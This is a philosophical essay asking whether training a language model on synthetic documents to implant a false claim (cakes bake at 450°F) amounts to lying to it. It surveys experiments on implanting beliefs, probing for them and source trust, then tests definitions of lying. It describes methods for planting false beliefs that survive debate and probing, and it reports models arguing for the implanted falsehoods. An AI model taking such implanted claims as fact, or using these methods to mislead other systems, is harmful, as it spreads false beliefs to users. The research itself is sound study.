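The film *Good Bye, Lenin!* (2003) is an even better comparison for the critic. A woman in East Berlin falls into a coma shortly before the Wall comes down. When she wakes months later, her doctors warn that a shock could kill her, so her son hides the news that her country is collapsing. His friend records fake television bulletins in which East Germany carries on as before, and the son plays them to her as live broadcasts. The newsreader speaks as if to the whole country, but the mother is the only viewer.

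Most people would say that the son and his friend were lying to her, even though the bulletin is worded for a nationwide audience that isn't watching. By the same reasoning, it doesn't seem to matter that Maureen Pratt's article is worded for newspaper readers who don't exist.

I think the best answer is in how the trick is supposed to work.

The woman takes the newsreader to be speaking to viewers like her, and her son is counting on that. The researchers' plan doesn't require the model to see itself as one of the newspaper's readers. They would be just as satisfied if it came to treat 450°F as correct without registering who the article was for. If the son could have preserved his mother's beliefs by adjusting her brain while the bulletin played, the newsreader's greeting to the viewers wouldn't have mattered.

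A researcher can easily address a model directly, for example by typing, "Please believe me, cakes really do need 450°F." Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* distinguishes cases like this from merely presenting false facts. It accepts that developers may sometimes need to give AIs false information for safety, but suggests that they might still avoid the worst cases, such as earnestly begging an AI for its trust. Begging is necessarily addressed to someone, whereas a false document in a training corpus need not address the model at all.

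### Which model?

"The model" could refer to several things, and a critic who says the researchers addressed it should be able to say which one.

The narrowest candidate for the addressee is the set of weights at a single step of training. With 40,000 cake documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, a program that handled 32 documents at a time would take 2,500 steps, and each would leave slightly different weights. The weights that process Maureen Pratt's article haven't yet changed in response to it, and if the program uses each document only once, the changed weights may never process it. So at this scale, one set of weights receives the article and a different set contains what was learned from it. Weights are also a poor candidate for a listener because, in Congdon's account of Chalmers's argument, they are only numbers, and nothing happens until hardware runs a computation with them.

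People also change while they read, but a newspaper still addresses the same reader from start to finish. It makes more sense to treat the network that persists throughout training as the possible addressee. Llama 3.3 could already process English before it trained on any cake documents, and the network that recommends 450°F afterwards is a continuation of it. The network doesn't need to hold the belief before training to be an addressee. The baker's rival didn't believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F until she told him, and a person persuaded by the three-hundredth advertisement is the same person who ignored the first.

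(The timing would matter if researchers mixed the documents into pretraining from the start. A network begins with random weights and can't make anything of a sentence. The earliest documents would be like bedtime stories for a newborn, who is on Mahon's list of those to whom one can't lie.)

Processing a text isn't enough to make the network its addressee. During pretraining the network processes love letters, court judgments, spam and computer code, and hardly any of their writers were addressing it. The critic can reply that the researchers, unlike these writers, chose their documents with this network in mind. But choosing a text for someone isn't the same as telling them what it says. A librarian who gives a pupil a book she knows is full of errors, in order to mislead him, acts deceitfully, but the errors are still the author's statements.

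It is also unclear whether the network itself acquires the belief. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is dealing with "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". A network that can write convincing dialogue for both an astronomer and a flat-earther doesn't obviously share the opinions of either. If training does produce a belief that cakes bake at 450°F, the believer may be the Assistant character rather than the network.

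That character, the chat persona, is probably what most people have in mind when they talk about lying to a model. It answers questions, and it expresses discomfort when asked how it feels about having false beliefs. But researchers usually train the model on the cake documents as plain text, with no user or assistant in them. Suppose a prankster misinforms a novelist about baking, and the baker in her next novel confidently sets his oven to 450°F. The prankster has lied to the novelist, but it would be strange to say he had lied to the baker, even though the baker is the one who now has the temperature wrong.

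When Slocum and colleagues used conversations instead of documents, the persona still wasn't the addressee. If a user in a training example asks about cakes and the assistant recommends 450°F, the assistant is the one making the false claim.

Chalmers's view of what people talk to makes the persona an even less likely addressee during training. He thinks they talk to a thread, a series of computations in which each one inherits the history of the conversation so far. He rejects the model itself, and he rejects any particular piece of hardware because a company's servers may handle many conversations at once and move each of them between machines. He also rejects a single running copy spread over several machines, because a company can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace what the user is talking to.

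*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* cites Chalmers's comparison of a thread to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The cart runs on hardware in many places, and no one machine contains it, yet customers can reliably put things in it and take them out. Chalmers regards the cart as a perfectly real virtual object, which suggests that a thread may not be too insubstantial to be a listener.

Training a network on the cake documents doesn't involve a conversation thread. The network processes Maureen Pratt's article, the program adjusts the weights, and the network then processes the next document, which doesn't continue any conversation. If people talk to threads, then the researchers weren't talking to anything in training.

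Congdon accepts the general approach but doubts that threads are as unified as Chalmers suggests. A developer could in principle have two models take turns producing the tokens of one reply, and Congdon expects the reply would still make sense. A user can also reverse a model's apparent beliefs by telling it to play a villain. Congdon would therefore tie whatever is there to the production of each token, given the text so far and the weights in use. If he is right, it is harder to identify an addressee even in an ordinary chat, and the critic is no closer to finding one in training.

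### Letters to the future

The remaining candidates are the copies of the trained model that people later use. They are the ones that recommend 450°F, and none of them exists during training.

A model's inability to understand a document when it is written doesn't by itself rule the model out as an addressee. A writer can address someone who doesn't yet exist, or who can't yet understand, as long as she expects that person to read and understand her words later. For example, a dying woman might write a letter for her baby daughter to open at eighteen, saying that the girl's father died at sea when she knows he is living in the next town. She has lied to her daughter even though the baby can't read yet, and the same would be true if she had written the letter before the child was born.

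The daughter, however, will eventually open the letter, whereas a deployed copy of the cake model is never shown the documents. They changed the weights before the user started the conversation, so the copy has the false belief from the start without having received the supposed lie.

The critic might point out that the daughter at forty no longer has the letter in front of her either. Her mother still lied to her, because she is the person who read it. Perhaps the deployed copies inherit the network's past in the same way, and count as having been told whatever it was told in training.

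This depends on whether the copies and the network are the same individual, and asking the model won't settle it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models to adopt different ideas of what "I" refers to, including the weights, a single instance, and the whole family of a model's versions and successors "taken as one self". A model that adopted the family view could say it was there when the network was trained on the cake documents, while one that identified with a single instance could say it wasn't. Each would be repeating what its training had taught it about itself.

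Even if the copies do inherit the network's past, they inherit only what happened to it. The forty-year-old was lied to because her mother had addressed her eighteen-year-old self. The copies were addressed in this way only if the researchers were addressing the network when they trained it on Maureen Pratt's article.

None of these complications arise when someone types the cake claim into a chat. The same thread receives the claim, is its addressee, and is meant to believe it.

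## What a weight update does with a document, compared with being told something

When the baker tells her rival that cakes bake at 450°F, he realises that she is making a claim about ovens and decides whether to believe it. A model that gets the same sentence in a chat can do something similar, and may well reply that the figure is wrong. In training, the model can't reply. A program measures how badly the model predicted the sentence and adjusts the weights, which is at best an unusual way of telling the model something.

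### Telling and uptake

Austin held that some speech acts fail without uptake, meaning the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing. If you shout "The ice is thin!" at a skater who doesn't hear you, or who thinks you are singing, you haven't warned him. Uptake doesn't require agreement, so you have still warned a skater who understands you and carries on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion notes that uptake matters more for some verbs than for others. Bill says that the station is closed, believing that Lisa is in the room, but she has already left. He has asserted that the station is closed, but he hasn't told Lisa. So even if a critic could show that the researchers assert the cake claim, the researchers might still not have told it to the model.

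Uptake isn't enough for telling either, since agents on a wiretap understand what the callers say, but the callers aren't telling them anything. The philosopher Paul Faulkner adds that the speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, and to believe it because she recognises that intention. The same encyclopedia entry derives a very similar definition of assertion from Grice, but there the recognition only has to be part of the hearer's reason for believing.

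This describes something ordinary. The rival's only evidence for 450°F is that the baker, who ought to know, evidently wants him to believe it. He assumes that she wouldn't want this unless it were true. She could instead have secretly tampered with his thermometer to produce the same belief, but that plan would have failed if he had recognised her intention.

Searle thought Grice's account required too much, because people can tell someone something without hoping to convince them. For Searle, the speaker only has to intend the hearer to understand what she is doing by recognising that intention. The dispute makes little difference to the cake documents, because the researchers don't want the model to recognise any of their intentions.

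A critic can answer that the documents may still rely on the model's trust. If the model comes to believe the 450°F figure because it trusts newspapers, then the researchers are exploiting that trust, whatever they intended. Whether training works this way is partly an empirical question, and the arithmetic of the weight update is the first thing to examine.

### One step of training

For a document made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, the training loss is

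L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

The document's loss is the sum of the losses at each position. Here, p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after processing the first.

Suppose a document contains the words "bake the cake at 450°F". For simplicity, this example treats "350" and "450" as single tokens. After "bake the cake at", the untrained model gives 350 a probability of 0.90, 450 a probability of 0.02, and all other tokens a combined probability of 0.08. The next token in the document is 450, so this position adds −log 0.02, or 3.91, to the loss.

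The model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability the model gave to that token, minus one if that token came next. A step of size one subtracts this gradient from the logit.

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
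|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 450 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The probability of 450 has risen from 0.02 to about 0.11, and the loss at this position has dropped from 3.91 to 2.22. Two more steps of the same size would raise the probability to 0.35 and then to 0.61. Real training changes the weights rather than the logits themselves and takes much smaller steps, so one document barely shifts the model, but the shift is in the same direction.

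The model never receives the figure 3.91. A pupil who writes "350" in a blank and gets it back marked with a red cross has, in a sense, learned from the teacher that 350 is wrong. She sees the cross, understands what the teacher means by it, and can argue. The training program instead changes the network so that its answer comes out differently next time, without showing it any such mark.

### Reading and writing at once

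The loss measures how likely the model was to produce the document. A reader of Maureen Pratt's article sees the figure 450 on the page, but the model must predict the figure before seeing it. In that respect, training puts the model in the writer's position rather than the reader's.

Nothing in the formula represents sincerity. If an honest cook, a liar and a comedian all write "bake the cake at 450°F" after the same preceding words, the loss is identical. The probabilities are predictions about text rather than opinions about cakes. Someone who knows that cakes need 350°F might still bet on 450 as the next word of a parody cookbook. Each update makes the model better at predicting that a document of this kind will continue with 450. This doesn't by itself imply that the model will recommend 450°F to people who want to bake, so it is rather surprising that it does.

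Still, the network also takes the document as input. Once the program has scored the prediction of 450, the number becomes part of the context from which the network predicts the following words. That context affects the weights only if the program scores some of the text that follows. Sutradhar and Roger print a document that begins with a 45-token prompt announcing that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, followed by a 187-token article. The program scores only the article, so the prompt affects the weights only by changing how well the network predicts the article.

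Some form of uptake may therefore happen in training. While processing Maureen Pratt's article, a capable network may well represent it as a news report claiming that bakers use 450°F. That representation can affect the update, because the program computes the gradient from the network's internal activity.

Training has no step at which the network could reject a claim. The philosopher Mark Jary argues that an assertion, unlike an order or other ways of transferring information, is subject to the hearer's safeguards. One safeguard is social: people can punish a speaker who misleads them. The other is cognitive: before accepting what she hears, the hearer can consider the speaker as someone who has, or wants to seem to have, certain beliefs. A training program applies the update regardless of what the network represents about the writer. If the network has any safeguard, it must be in how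 its own activity shapes the gradient, so that sentences from dubious sources change its beliefs less than others do.

### How firmly the belief holds

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by how badly they clash with the model's existing knowledge. Some concern events after its training data ends. Others change earlier, real events, for example by having the golfer Dustin Johnson turn down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contains plausible technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth group, the egregious claims, contradicts basic knowledge.

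The researchers compared SDF with two alternatives. The first put the claim in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 prompts for each claim, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the best. The second was AlphaEdit, which rewrites single associations in the weights, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, without documents.

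AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompting and SDF both got the model to use most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For instance, when the implanted claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Beliefs implanted by English SDF documents were just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

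Prompting worked less well than SDF once someone challenged the model. In debates with a second model, prompted models often gave in. SDF models mostly didn't, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context. Even telling them in the system prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false made only a slight difference.

Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's belief in implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason at increasing length, up to about 1,200 tokens. It rarely changed its position partway through. In one transcript, it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

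The probes gave more mixed results. Probes trained on ordinary general knowledge classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then searched for any single direction in the model's internal activity that separated the false claims from the true ones. It picked out most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ends and three of the five that altered earlier events. Synthetic documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, however, and the probe may have detected traces of those words rather than disbelief.

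SDF works poorly for egregious claims. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model used the false gravity law in physics problems but rejected it on closer examination.

For most claims, then, the model has learned much more than a phrase to repeat. But the strength of a belief doesn't reliably show where it came from, since people hold firmly to things they have heard from others as well as things they have seen for themselves.

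### What the belief depends on

How strongly a model comes to believe a claim depends partly on the number of documents it is trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (one to five million tokens), and belief in egregious claims kept getting stronger with more.

The baker needed only one sentence, and someone who takes a speaker's word for something doesn't normally have to hear it 2,000 times. But this comparison is a little unfair, because researchers keep each update small to avoid damaging the model. A single large update on one document might make the network believe the claim at once but also forget a good deal else.

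The kind of repetition that works is better evidence. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer documents, so the model trained on each one many times. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of documents substantially without weakening the belief. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. The model behaves rather like that man, who counts copies of the same report as further evidence instead of weighing testimony.

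Variety did matter for egregious claims. When training repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one claim fell from 80% to 50%. One would expect this drop from a sceptic who wants more witnesses, but also from a network that starts to memorise the wording when it sees the same text 20 times.

The effect of the model's starting point also fits both interpretations. The best predictor of success was the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. A sceptical listener is harder to persuade of unlikely things, but in the worked example, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 also needs more steps than one that starts at 0.30, without any scepticism being involved.

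If the model trusted the documents' supposed writers, their credentials should matter, but the experiments with rewritten documents gave no clear sign that they do. Slocum and colleagues also asked the original Llama to judge how machine-written the documents looked. It rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Perhaps the model doesn't assess realism during training, or perhaps it does and this has little effect on the update, but neither is much like a person believing a journalist.

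Another experiment kept the corpus at 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts the generator worked from, down to a corpus that only paraphrased the universe context. The variety of prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim elsewhere, for example in estimating a quantity several steps removed from it. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn to predict paraphrases by learning particular wording, whereas the simplest way to predict oven manuals, news reports and school handouts together is to change what they have in common, which is what the network treats as the temperature for baking cakes.

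Training on conversations tests more directly whether a model learns from being told something. Developers normally train the model to predict only the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. Slocum and colleagues found that this implanted weaker beliefs than training on documents did, but that conversations worked as well as documents when the model was also trained to predict the user's messages.

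In the conversation that Slocum and colleagues print, the user asks for a reading list on baking temperatures and never mentions 450°F. The assistant supplies the figure, so it would be hard to explain what the model learned by saying that it took the user's word for it. The model learned more when it was trained to produce both sides of the exchange than when it produced only one, although some of the gain may come from having more text to learn from.

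*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on such reactions take on the beliefs that would explain them. In six models, the shift ranged from 14 to 23 percentage points on types of test item left out of the training. Removing the test situations most similar to the training ones made little difference. If anyone is speaking in such text, it is the character that the model is learning to play. A person can similarly talk himself into a belief without anyone having told him anything.

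### Learning which sources to trust

The loss contains no term for a source's reliability, but the text may contain clues to it. The contents of a Wikipedia article help predict many other pages, which is mostly not true of a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. So a network could reduce its loss by relying more on text that looks like Wikipedia.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and another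 marked definitions that never did.

Next, they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was right. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear, and it appeared in several other models. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

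The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with virtually the same training loss, but it made more use of one kind when answering questions. This is the best evidence so far that a network can learn a sentence without taking it as true, as a hearer does with a speaker she distrusts. In a variation where the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model followed the tag even when the answers contradicted it, as people do with an expert who has an excellent record.

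*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers an explanation in terms of inference, in which the reliability of each source is a hypothesis. The model is trained on facts from a source, then on text that confirms or contradicts them, and it favours the hypothesis that fits. If that is right, what the model learns includes something like a judgement about the source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation. After the first round of training, an update on a definition with the reliable tag tends to push the weights in the same direction as an update on the matching question and answer. The two directions agree less when the definition has the unreliable tag. The researchers measured this difference but couldn't establish why it occurs. They also used probes to check whether the model, while answering a question, represented which tag the definition had carried. In their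 standard setup, the probes found no trace of it. So the model probably wasn't recalling that the definition of xyz came from an unreliable source and discounting it for that reason.

Two other results fit badly with the idea that the model was accepting or rejecting what it had been told. First, the effect disappeared when the famous person's name came before the alias, and overall performance was also very poor. Someone who trusts you learns the same thing from "xyz is Cleopatra" as from "Cleopatra is xyz", but a system that learns by predicting the next token gets practice at producing "Cleopatra" after "xyz" only from the first sentence. Second, in one test, the model made more use of definitions with a brand-new tag than of those with a tag whose definitions had always been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, and it went away when they combined the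 two rounds of training.

Slocum and colleagues had this work in mind when they carried out their credibility rewrites, and the two sets of findings are compatible. In the alias experiment, the tag perfectly predicted which definitions were right, and the model had thousands of chances to learn that. In a cake corpus, the documents all agree, whoever supposedly wrote them, so the network gains little by telling the writers apart.

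Later tests show that models do respond to sources named in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from different sources, and they consistently preferred the more credible source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source recommended a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt stated how reliable that source was. When the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the paper's measure of how far the source swayed the model rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Google's Gemma and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4.

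Many models can assess a source, and do so when a claim is in their context, but SDF doesn't seem to use this ability much.

### The same claim in the prompt

Prompting is the case that most resembles telling. Sutradhar and Roger compared prompting a model with false claims to training it on them, mostly with Qwen3-8B. For prompting, they placed the claims between special tags in the system prompt and asked questions whose answers depended on them.

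The untrained model often went along with the claim but almost always attributed it to the prompt, much as a person who has just heard something surprising might say, "According to my neighbour, the bridge is shut." Models trained on documents about a claim answered as if from their own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any claim between the tags as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of falsehoods, each time with the relevant claim in the prompt, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the untrained model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt in 9% of responses. Training on 100 falsehoods raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%.

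These beliefs were shallower than those implanted by ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 SDF models for comparison, each on 10,000 documents about one claim, and those models' beliefs held up better when a user twice insisted that authoritative sources contradicted them. The model that took its claims from the prompt also kept citing the prompt for events after its training data ended, where it had no knowledge of its own. Further training that penalised mentioning the prompt made it do so less, but Sutradhar and Roger concede that this may have taught it to stop mentioning its source without changing how strongly it believed the claims.

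They also used a technique that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the prompt contained a false claim, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the untrained model well above their usual level. In the model they had trained to accept claims from the prompt, those words appeared no more than they did for true facts. The same was true of an ordinary SDF model for the claim it had been trained on, but its internal activity still marked other false claims as false.

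At the learning rate they chose (the setting that controls the size of each update), the model learned to act on false claims when the prompt contained them. Without the claims in the prompt, training left its belief in them unchanged, although the documents treated them as true. This is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that a model in training believes what its documents say, since a person who hears a headline before reading the article doesn't believe the article any less.

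This may be because a prompt stating that the Great Red Spot has disappeared makes an article about its disappearance easy to predict, which leaves little loss for training to reduce by changing what the model believes about Jupiter. Around 500 documents per claim may also have been too few, since Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least 2,000. But at higher learning rates, the same training did make the model believe the claims without the prompt, so 500 can be enough.

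Ordinary SDF also made models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, a side effect that telling people things doesn't have. If the baker's rival believes her about the oven, he doesn't become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. Sutradhar and Roger measured how likely models were to call various things real or fictional, including Hogwarts and some made-up minerals and rivers. Training on documents about a single false claim blurred the distinction, but the model that took its claims from the prompt mostly kept it.

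### Taking someone's word for it

A trained model's output doesn't identify where the model learned a claim, but this is weak evidence that the model wasn't told it. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France because somebody told them, and hardly anyone remembers who. Whether a model was told something depends on what happened when the belief formed.

Training on documents still relies partly on the model's understanding. SDF works because a network that already understands English processes thousands of documents that fit together. Clear and consistent documents work best, as they would with a human reader. AlphaEdit comes closer to bypassing that understanding, since it writes an association into the weights without giving the network anything to read about it, and its results are poor.

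A translator who spends a year on pulp thrillers set in Venice understands every sentence and has to write each one herself in her own language. By the end she may be sure that the city's police travel in black boats, because all the novelists took it for granted. Nobody told her this, and if asked whether she trusted the novelists about police boats, she would probably say the question had never come up. SDF is more like this than like the baker's conversation with her rival, although the translator could have stopped at any time to wonder whether it was true.

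Even if future models learn much more from reputable newspapers than from anonymous posts, this wouldn't amount to telling on Faulkner's definition. That answers the critic's best reply, which is that reliability cues can change how much a network learns from a sentence, and that models may get better at using them as they grow. People who rely more on a thermometer from a good manufacturer than on one from a market stall are also judging how good the evidence is, and nobody has to have told them anything.

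To be told something, the model would have to believe the claim because it recognised that someone wanted it to, and that person would have to be counting on this. Researchers would come much closer to telling the model something if they knew that it deferred to food correspondents and gave Maureen Pratt her byline for that reason. They would be exploiting trust in the ordinary sense. But the model would be trusting Pratt, who doesn't exist, and it still wouldn't be taking the researchers' word for anything.

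## Whether a training corpus is a setting that vouches for truth

Sometimes people rely on a claim because of where they find it. A patient can rely on the dose printed on a medicine bottle without knowing who wrote the label, because medicine labels are meant to be right. The patient couldn't rely on the same dose in a comic novel that way. So a critic of SDF can admit that the model didn't take anyone's word for 450°F and still object that the researchers put the claim where claims ought to be true.

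Many definitions of lying require both an untruthful statement and something that vouches for its truth, such as a promise, a rule against speaking falsely, or a responsibility that the speaker takes on. It is doubtful that the researchers stated anything to the model. But if they did state that cakes bake at 450°F, they lied under these definitions only if something also vouched for the truth of that statement.

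### Promises and guarantees

Chisholm and Feehan distinguish asserting something from merely stating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their definition, a speaker asserts a claim to a hearer if he states it under conditions that he believes justify the hearer in believing that the speaker accepts the claim and is trying to get the hearer to believe that he accepts it. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false or not true. They conclude that lying, unlike other kinds of deception, is essentially a breach of faith.

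Mahon's example in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* is John Profumo, the British war minister who told the House of Commons in 1963 that there had been no impropriety in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler. He had had an affair with her, and he expected the House to think he was saying what he believed.

The researchers differ from Profumo in that they don't expect the model to believe anything about them, so they don't think it is justified in believing that they accept the 450°F figure. A reader might be justified in thinking that Maureen Pratt accepts it, but her opinion is irrelevant if the researchers made the statement.

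A critic could reply that the definition is too narrow. In an example from Kant, a thief seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where he keeps his money, and the man says he has none. Chisholm and Feehan hold that the man has asserted nothing and hasn't lied, because he doesn't believe the thief is justified in trusting him. As Mahon points out, it seems to follow that nobody can lie to a murderer who comes to the door asking where a friend is hiding, which is hard to accept. But loosening the definition to cover these cases wouldn't make it cover SDF, because the thief knows who is speaking to him and has to decide whether the man means it, and there is no such speaker for the cake model.

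Charles Fried rejected Chisholm and Feehan's definition partly because of cases like these. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), he argued that a speaker who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, and invites the hearer to believe it less on the evidence than "on the faith of the statement". In a lie, that promise is "made and broken at the same moment". For Fried, a liar makes a statement he believes is false, implicitly assures the hearer that it is true, and intends the hearer to believe it because of that assurance.

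The researchers intend the model to believe the cake claim. For the documents to count as assertions, the researchers would also have to want the model to believe the claim because they had assured it that the claim was true, but their method doesn't depend on this. They improve their results by making the documents more numerous, direct and consistent, which in Fried's terms strengthens the evidence.

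Carson, who doesn't think that a liar has to intend to deceive, kept the idea of a promise and called it a warrant. On his first definition, from 2006, a person lies to someone if:

1. she makes a false statement to them;
2. she believes that it is false or probably false (or at least doesn't believe that it is true);
3. she makes it in a context in which she thereby warrants its truth to them; and
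4. she doesn't take herself to be *not* warranting its truth.

In *Lying and Deception* (2010), he added a second definition, which replaces the last two conditions with one, that the speaker intends to warrant the statement's truth. He was also willing to drop the requirement that the statement be false, though this makes no difference to the cake example.

The first definition is more useful to the critic because a speaker can guarantee that a statement is true just by making it in a certain context. If a training corpus is such a context, the researchers guaranteed the 450°F figure by putting it there, whether or not they meant to. But under the fourth condition, a researcher who has thought about the matter and concluded that she isn't guaranteeing anything hasn't lied, even if she is wrong about the context. The second definition excuses the researchers more generally because it requires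 them to intend the guarantee, and it would be very strange for them to intend to guarantee a figure they publicly call false.

Jennifer Saul combines Carson's third and fourth conditions into one. On her definition, people lie if they say something they believe to be false and take themselves to be in a warranting context, as long as they aren't using metaphor, hyperbole or irony, or making a linguistic error. Whether the researchers lied therefore depends on how they see a training corpus. If they think of it as a place where people vouch for what they put in, they lied by putting the cake documents there.

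### Rules, common ground and commitment

*What is Lying?* (Fallis 2009) defines lying in terms of a rule instead of a promise. Grice held that certain maxims govern ordinary conversation, including "Do not say what you believe to be false." On Fallis's definition, a person lies if he states something he believes is false and believes that this maxim is in effect as a norm of conversation. A man who tells a woman at a Washington party that he is the Prince of Denmark, to impress her, is lying, but he isn't lying if he says it as his line in a play.

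On Fallis's definition, a speaker lies only if she believes that Grice's maxim is in effect "as a norm of conversation". Fallis imagines a monarch who dislikes hearing anything false, even in jest, so that it is impolite to say false things in her presence. Someone who tells her with a wink that he is the Prince of Denmark breaks a rule against saying false things, but he hasn't lied, because the rule is one of court etiquette. An AI company might similarly forbid its staff to put false text in training data. A researcher who slipped in the cake documents would break that rule, but a data-quality policy isn't a norm of conversation either. She lied only if she believed that the maxim was in effect between her and the model while the training program was running.

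Fallis later revised the definition because it wrongly counted some ironic remarks as lies. When Mark Antony tells the Romans that Brutus is an honourable man, the maxim is in effect, but he breaks it openly and wants the crowd to understand the opposite. In 2012, Fallis proposed that a liar intends to violate the norm against communicating something false or, more simply, that a liar intends to communicate something false by communicating what he says.

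The simpler version is promising for the critic, since the researchers do want to get a false idea across. But Marsili (2020), in *Lying, speech acts, and commitment*, objects that Fallis doesn't explain what counts as communicating. Suppose Luisa says, "I conjecture that the blood on the blade is Reza's," knowing that it isn't. She wants to get across that the blood is Reza's, so in the ordinary sense of the word she intends to communicate something false. Yet if someone accuses her of lying, she can fairly reply that she only made a conjecture. So a sense of "communicate" broad enough to cover SDF also counts merely misleading remarks as lies. In a 2013 paper, Fallis proposed instead that the liar intends to represent herself as believing what she says, and the researchers plainly don't intend that.

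On Stokke's account, a liar proposes adding a claim he believes is false to the common ground, the set of claims everyone in the conversation accepts. People also add claims to the common ground when they say "let us suppose", so Stokke specifies that the liar's claim is meant for the official common ground, which holds what the parties accept in earnest and not just for the moment. The researchers want the model to accept the 450°F figure without accepting it themselves, so they aren't proposing to add it to a common ground.

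The critic might look instead at how the model behaves after training, but a model can take 450°F for granted without anybody having proposed it. If a user says, "Since cakes need 450°F, which of my tins will warp?", the cake model will probably answer without objecting. Marsili reports that Stokke suggests a test of this kind, on which a claim has entered the common ground if people can afterwards take it for granted without prompting questions or protests. But orders can pass this test too. If Adriano commands Beppe to steal a chicken, Carmen can say, "When you steal the chicken, you can use my cutters," though nobody has asserted that Beppe will steal it. Keiser's *The Limits of Acceptance* (2020) surveys several ways of making the common-ground approach more precise and finds that none gives a clear, non-circular way to check what it implies in disputed cases.

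Marsili's own definition of lying is based on commitment. A speaker lies if she says something insincerely and, by saying it, takes on two responsibilities for its content. The first, accountability, means that other people may criticise her if the claim turns out to be false. The second, discursive responsibility, is an expectation that she will defend the claim or take it back when someone asks "How do you know?" or "Is that true?" In later work on assertion, Marsili adds that the speaker must present the claim as true and express it outright instead of presupposing it.

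It makes no sense to ask the researchers to defend the 450°F figure, since they openly call it false. Profumo, by contrast, had to defend his statement or withdraw it when asked how it could be true.

People may still blame the researchers for what they did to the model, but blame doesn't show that the researchers made a claim. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* gives an example in which two colleagues are absent from a dinner, and a man who knows the innocent reasons says, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." People can criticise him for the malicious suggestion, but if they ask how he knows, he can answer that he was only guessing.

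| Account | What lying requires besides an untruthful statement | Do the researchers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chisholm and Feehan | The speaker believes the hearer is justified in thinking that he means it and wants the hearer to see that he does | No |
| Fried | An implied promise of truth, intended as the hearer's reason for believing | No |
| Carson, first definition | A context that makes the statement a guarantee, and a speaker who doesn't think otherwise | Depends on the context and on their view of it |
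| Carson, second definition | An intention to guarantee the statement | No |
| Saul | The speaker thinks the context is a warranting one | Only if they see training that way |
| Fallis, first definition | The speaker thinks a norm of conversation forbids saying what she believes is false | No |
| Fallis, revised | An intention to communicate something false | Only in a very broad sense of "communicate" |
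| Stokke | A proposal to add the claim to the official common ground | No |
| Marsili | Accountability for the claim and a responsibility to defend it | No |

The critic's argument is most likely to succeed under Carson's first definition and Saul's. Both leave open whether a training corpus is a context in which people vouch for what they put in it.

### Nobody vouches for the internet

There is a strong case that a training corpus is not a setting that vouches for truth. Pretraining text contains novels, spam, propaganda, honest mistakes, and arguments in which at least one side must be wrong. Nobody has checked it all, and nobody tells the network which parts are true. A witness in court, by contrast, takes an oath, answers questions, and risks prison if she lies. A network can't ask Maureen Pratt how she knows what professional bakers do, or hold her to account if she is wrong.

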